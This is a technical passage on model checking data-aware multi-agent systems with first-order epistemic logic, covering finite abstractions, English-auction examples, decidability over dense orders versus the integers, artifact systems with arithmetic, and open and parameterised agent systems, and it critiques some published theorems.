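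The specification language, tFO-CTLK, extends FO-CTLK by giving every variable a type, such as item or price, and by letting formulas use infinite background relations such as <. These relations are *rigid*, meaning they are the same in every state and for every agent. They do not count towards the active domain, which stays finite.

One of the auction properties is secrecy:

AG ∀it ¬∃tv K_j TValueᵢ(it, tv)

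The formula means that agent j, who is the auctioneer or another bidder, never knows bidder i's true value for any item. It holds because we can increase that value in any run, and every bid in the run is still allowed and agent j's tables stay the same. Agent j therefore cannot tell which value is the real one.

Another formula is meant to express that bidders can always raise a bid that is below their true value:

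AG ∀it, bd ( Bidᵢ(it, bd) → TValueᵢ(it, bd) ∨ EF ∃bd′ ( bd′ > bd ∧ Bidᵢ(it, bd′) ) )

This is false in the model as published. Once the auctioneer has ended the bidding for an item, nobody can raise a bid on it. A bidder also can't raise a bid if a rival's bid has reached the bidder's true value.

### Renamings that keep the order

The auction is not uniform in the original sense. If the highest bid is 50 and a bidder with a true value of 90 bids 60, swapping 60 and 90 gives a bid that the rules forbid.

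Belardinelli weakens the definition to require only that renamings that keep the order of the values preserve transitions. Renaming 50, 60 and 90 to 1, 2 and 3 still gives an allowed bid, and the definition no longer covers the swap because it changes the order. The new definition also requires the order to have no smallest or largest value and to be *dense*, meaning there is another value between any two. The rational numbers meet both requirements.

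By the theorem, a rigid, bounded system that is uniform in this weaker sense has a finite abstraction that agrees with it on a given tFO-CTLK formula. The required domain size is the same sum as for FO-CTLK, calculated separately for each type. With three items and four bidders, a state contains at most 27 prices (3 base prices, 12 true values and 12 bids). The formula about raising bids has two price variables, but the five agents can use five prices in one joint action, so 2 · 27 + 5 = 59 prices are enough.

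A finite set of prices cannot be dense, so the order is not rigid in the abstraction. Each state has its own order, which allows the abstraction to reuse names. Here a bidder with true value t raises a bid twice:

| Step | Current bid | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a < t |
| 2 | c | a < c < t |
| 3 | a | c < a < t |

At step 3, a stands for a new bid higher than c. If the order were fixed, only finitely many raises would be possible.

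This reuse causes a problem when a variable still holds the old value. Take a system with a single bid that starts at the constant 0 and rises at every step. It satisfies

AG ∀x ( Bid(x) → AX AX ∀y ( Bid(y) → x < y ) )

Under the published definition, a transition of the abstraction must respect the order only among the constants and the values in the two states it connects. Two steps after x was bound, its value may be in neither state. The abstraction then allows a successor state in which x < y is false, however many values the domain contains. So the theorem fails for some formulas that compare a remembered value with a later one, as the formula about raising bids does. The error in the proof is that it treats the order as rigid where the abstraction's order is not rigid.

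### Dense orders and counting

Model checking is still decidable for these systems, but the proof is different. Any order-preserving match between two finite sets of rational numbers extends to an order-preserving match of all rational numbers with themselves. For example, to match 50, 60 and 90 with 1, 2 and 3, we shrink the interval from 50 to 60 by a factor of 10 and the interval from 60 to 90 by a factor of 30, then shift the numbers outside them. If the match leaves the constants fixed, the extension can too.

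If all initial values are constants, uniformity implies that such a map turns every run of the system into another run. The truth of a formula in a state therefore depends only on the pattern of the tables and on how the values in the tables, the constants and the variables' values are ordered. In a b-bounded system with k variables in the formula, there are at most b + |Con| + k such values, which have finitely many arrangements, so a model checker can work with one example of each. The problem above does not arise because the arrangement includes remembered values. To find the successors of a state, the model checker tries a few new values from each interval between the existing ones.

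*Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types* (Calvanese, Delzanno and Montali, 2015) also proves decidability for dense linear orders. The proof uses an abstraction in which the order covers only the active domain and can change between states. The paper shows that adding a data type with a successor relation makes the problem undecidable.

The successor relation on the integers relates each n to n + 1. A renaming that preserves this relation and sends 5 to 8 must also send 6 to 9, 7 to 10, and so on. If 0 is a constant, no integer can be renamed, so a state with one number has infinitely many possible patterns, one for each integer. With a dense order instead of the successor relation, such a state has only three patterns, because the number is below 0, equal to 0 or above 0.

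With the successor relation Succ, the postcondition ∃x ∃y ( C(x) ∧ C′(y) ∧ Succ(x, y) ) adds one to the number in table C. With two such tables, a bounded system can again simulate a two-counter machine, so even checking whether the system can reach a halting state is undecidable.

The order < on the integers is already enough if the formula can carry values across time. Suppose every transition puts an arbitrary integer into a table called Probe. Then

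x < y ∧ ¬EX ∃z ( Probe(z) ∧ x < z ∧ z < y )

is true exactly when y = x + 1. The system can guess each new counter value, subject only to being larger or smaller than the old one, and store both. The formula then asks for a run to the halting state on which every change is a change by one. Over the rational numbers this does not work, because there is always another number between x and y.

### Arithmetic and database constraints

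In *Artifact Systems with Data Dependencies and Arithmetic*, Damaggio, Deutsch and Vianu allow linear equations and inequalities over the rational numbers. Their setting is linear-time, and their systems have a read-only database and a fixed set of variables. In their example, an online shop calculates what a customer owes as the product price plus shipping, minus any coupon.

Linear arithmetic includes adding one, so the problem is undecidable without a further restriction. The restriction used here is *feedback-freedom*, which allows a variable's new value to depend on its own earlier values only through some variable that stays unchanged in between. For example, the shop's customers can change the shipping method for the same product any number of times, because each new choice has to suit the product's weight but doesn't depend on the previous choice. A counter is not feedback-free, because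 each value comes directly from the one before and no other variable links them.

The decision procedure keeps a formula that describes what the run so far implies about the current values. For a counter, this formula needs more and more nested quantifiers as the run gets longer. In a feedback-free system with k variables, the quantifier depth is at most k² + q, where q is the greatest quantifier depth in the system's conditions. Only finitely many formulas within this bound differ in meaning, so the procedure can search for a run that returns to an earlier formula and then repeats forever.

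The upper bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of variables. A stricter condition, *acyclicity*, lowers the bound to a double exponential by ruling out even indirect links between different values of the same variable. Under acyclicity, a customer who wants a different shipping method would have to restart the whole order. Damaggio and colleagues report that many of the business processes they saw while working with IBM were feedback-free, and that a program can test for feedback freedom in polynomial space.

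The database may also have constraints. The shop looks up a product's weight when the customer chooses a shipping method, and a property may look it up again later. The two lookups are sure to agree only if the product code is a key, meaning that no two rows share it. The method works for sets of constraints on which the *chase* terminates. This procedure repeatedly adds the rows the constraints require and merges the values they force to be equal. If every special offer must refer to a listed product, the chase adds the missing products and stops. But if every employee must have a manager who is also an employee, it can keep adding managers forever.

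Felli and colleagues later defined a more abstract property, "finite summary", that guarantees a faithful finite abstraction for systems with linear arithmetic. *Verification of Hierarchical Artifact Systems* proves decidability for a model closer to GSM, with keys, foreign keys, arithmetic constraints, and a hierarchy of tasks that can run concurrently.

### Agents that come and go

In *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio let agents enter and leave during a run. There are finitely many types of agent, such as buyer and seller, but possibly infinitely many agents of each type. A global state lists the local database instances of the finitely many agents present, and a transition can lead to a state with different agents.

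Knowledge operators can now carry a variable. In a market where traders come and go, one specification is

AG ∀x ( Good(x) → ∃y AF ∀z K_z Price(y, x) )

This means that every good has a price such that every run reaches a point where all the agents present know that price. Quantifiers range over the agents present as well as the values in the tables, so ∀z covers every agent present at that point.

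An agent that has left considers no state possible, so K_z φ is true of it for every φ, even a contradiction. If ∀z came before AF, an agent could therefore satisfy the formula by leaving. Adding ∃v v = z after AF prevents this, because that condition is true only while z is present.

The abstraction requires each state to contain at most b agents and values in total, although infinitely many agents may take part over time. Renaming must also preserve the protocols, transitions and set of initial states. Then, for every formula, there is a finite system that satisfies it if and only if the original does. The number of names needed is the same sum as before, except that N becomes b times the largest number of parameters of any action, since up to b agents can act together. If b is 20 and actions have at most two parameters, 80 names are enough for the formula above.

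The theorem requires this many names for each type of agent and for the domain as a whole. It should also require this many for ordinary values such as prices, since a renaming cannot map an agent to a price. Belardinelli and colleagues leave open how to construct the finite system in practice.

This theorem does not cover English auctions, which need renamings that keep the order of prices. If the best price is 50, for example, renaming a new bid from 60 to 40 makes it invalid. The paper nevertheless mentions English auctions as an example of protocols that are preserved under renaming, on the grounds that any bid above the best price is valid.

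*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) uses a semantics based on interpreted systems to study systems that countably many agents can join and leave.

### Any number of identical agents

A designer may also want to know whether a property holds for every number of agents. *Parameterised Verification of Data-aware Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) describes a family of systems using one agent template and one environment. The system M(n) consists of the environment and n copies of the template. Each copy can read the environment's variables and has a few of its own, whose values come from an ordered and possibly infinite domain. At each step, either one agent acts alone, one agent acts together with the environment, or all agents and the environment act together.

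The number of agents, n, is fixed during a run, but there is a separate system M(n) for each n. Even if every M(n) is finite, checking them one at a time never ends. Belardinelli and colleagues state that this problem is undecidable in general, citing Apt and Kozen's 1986 paper on the limits of automatic verification for concurrent systems.

Checking a property for every number of agents is undecidable, as an encoding of two-counter machines shows. Each agent is either idle or belongs to one of the two counters, and the environment stores the machine state. To add one to a counter, an idle agent joins it. To test whether a counter is zero, the system uses a joint action in which every agent must take part. Members of that counter cannot perform it, so it can happen only when the counter is empty. With n agents, neither counter can exceed n, so each system is finite. The machine halts if and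 only if the system reaches the halting state for some n. An algorithm that decided whether the halting state is unreachable for every n would therefore decide the halting problem.

Belardinelli and colleagues check only existential formulas, which have no next-step or knowledge operators and can begin with universal quantifiers over m agents. This restriction does not make the problem decidable either. Suppose each step of the encoded machine also permanently uses up one idle agent. Then the machine never halts if and only if, for every n, some run uses up all the idle agents before the machine halts.

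Their procedure first restricts the data to a finite set of values. As before, an existential formula that is true in the restricted system is also true in the original. The procedure then checks a system with only max(2, m) agents and, if the formula is true there, concludes that it is true for every larger number of agents. A negative answer is inconclusive, but the user can try again with a different set of values. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) treats a similar problem by combining parameterised model checking with predicate abstraction, which describes data by the conditions it satisfies. Its specifications do not quantify over data.

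The second part assumes that the environment is *non-blocking*, meaning it can always join in an action that an agent is ready to take with it. The theorem states this assumption for the original system, but the conclusion can then be false. For example, suppose the environment has two tickets. An agent without a ticket can take one if it sees that one is left, and a show can start only if all agents act together, each with a ticket. This environment is non-blocking, and the show can start with two agents but not with three.

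Elsewhere in the paper, the condition applies to a translated version of the system. In that version, an agent that begins an action with the environment sets a flag, and the environment cannot join another agent's action until the first is complete. The translated system is therefore blocking whenever two agents are ready to act with the environment at the same time, so the condition excludes the paper's own example, an English auction with any number of bidders.

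In that example, the formula ∀a EF ( bidₐ = high ) means that every bidder can at some point have the highest bid. It is true before anyone bids, because bidₐ and high both start as "undefined". If we also require bidₐ to be defined, a witness needs only one price. The auctioneer opens the bidding, and bidder a sets its true value to that price and bids it. The other bidders can skip throughout, so the same run exists for every number of bidders. The same reasoning works for any formula EF ψ if ψ has no quantifiers over data and the witness includes no step in which all agents must act together.
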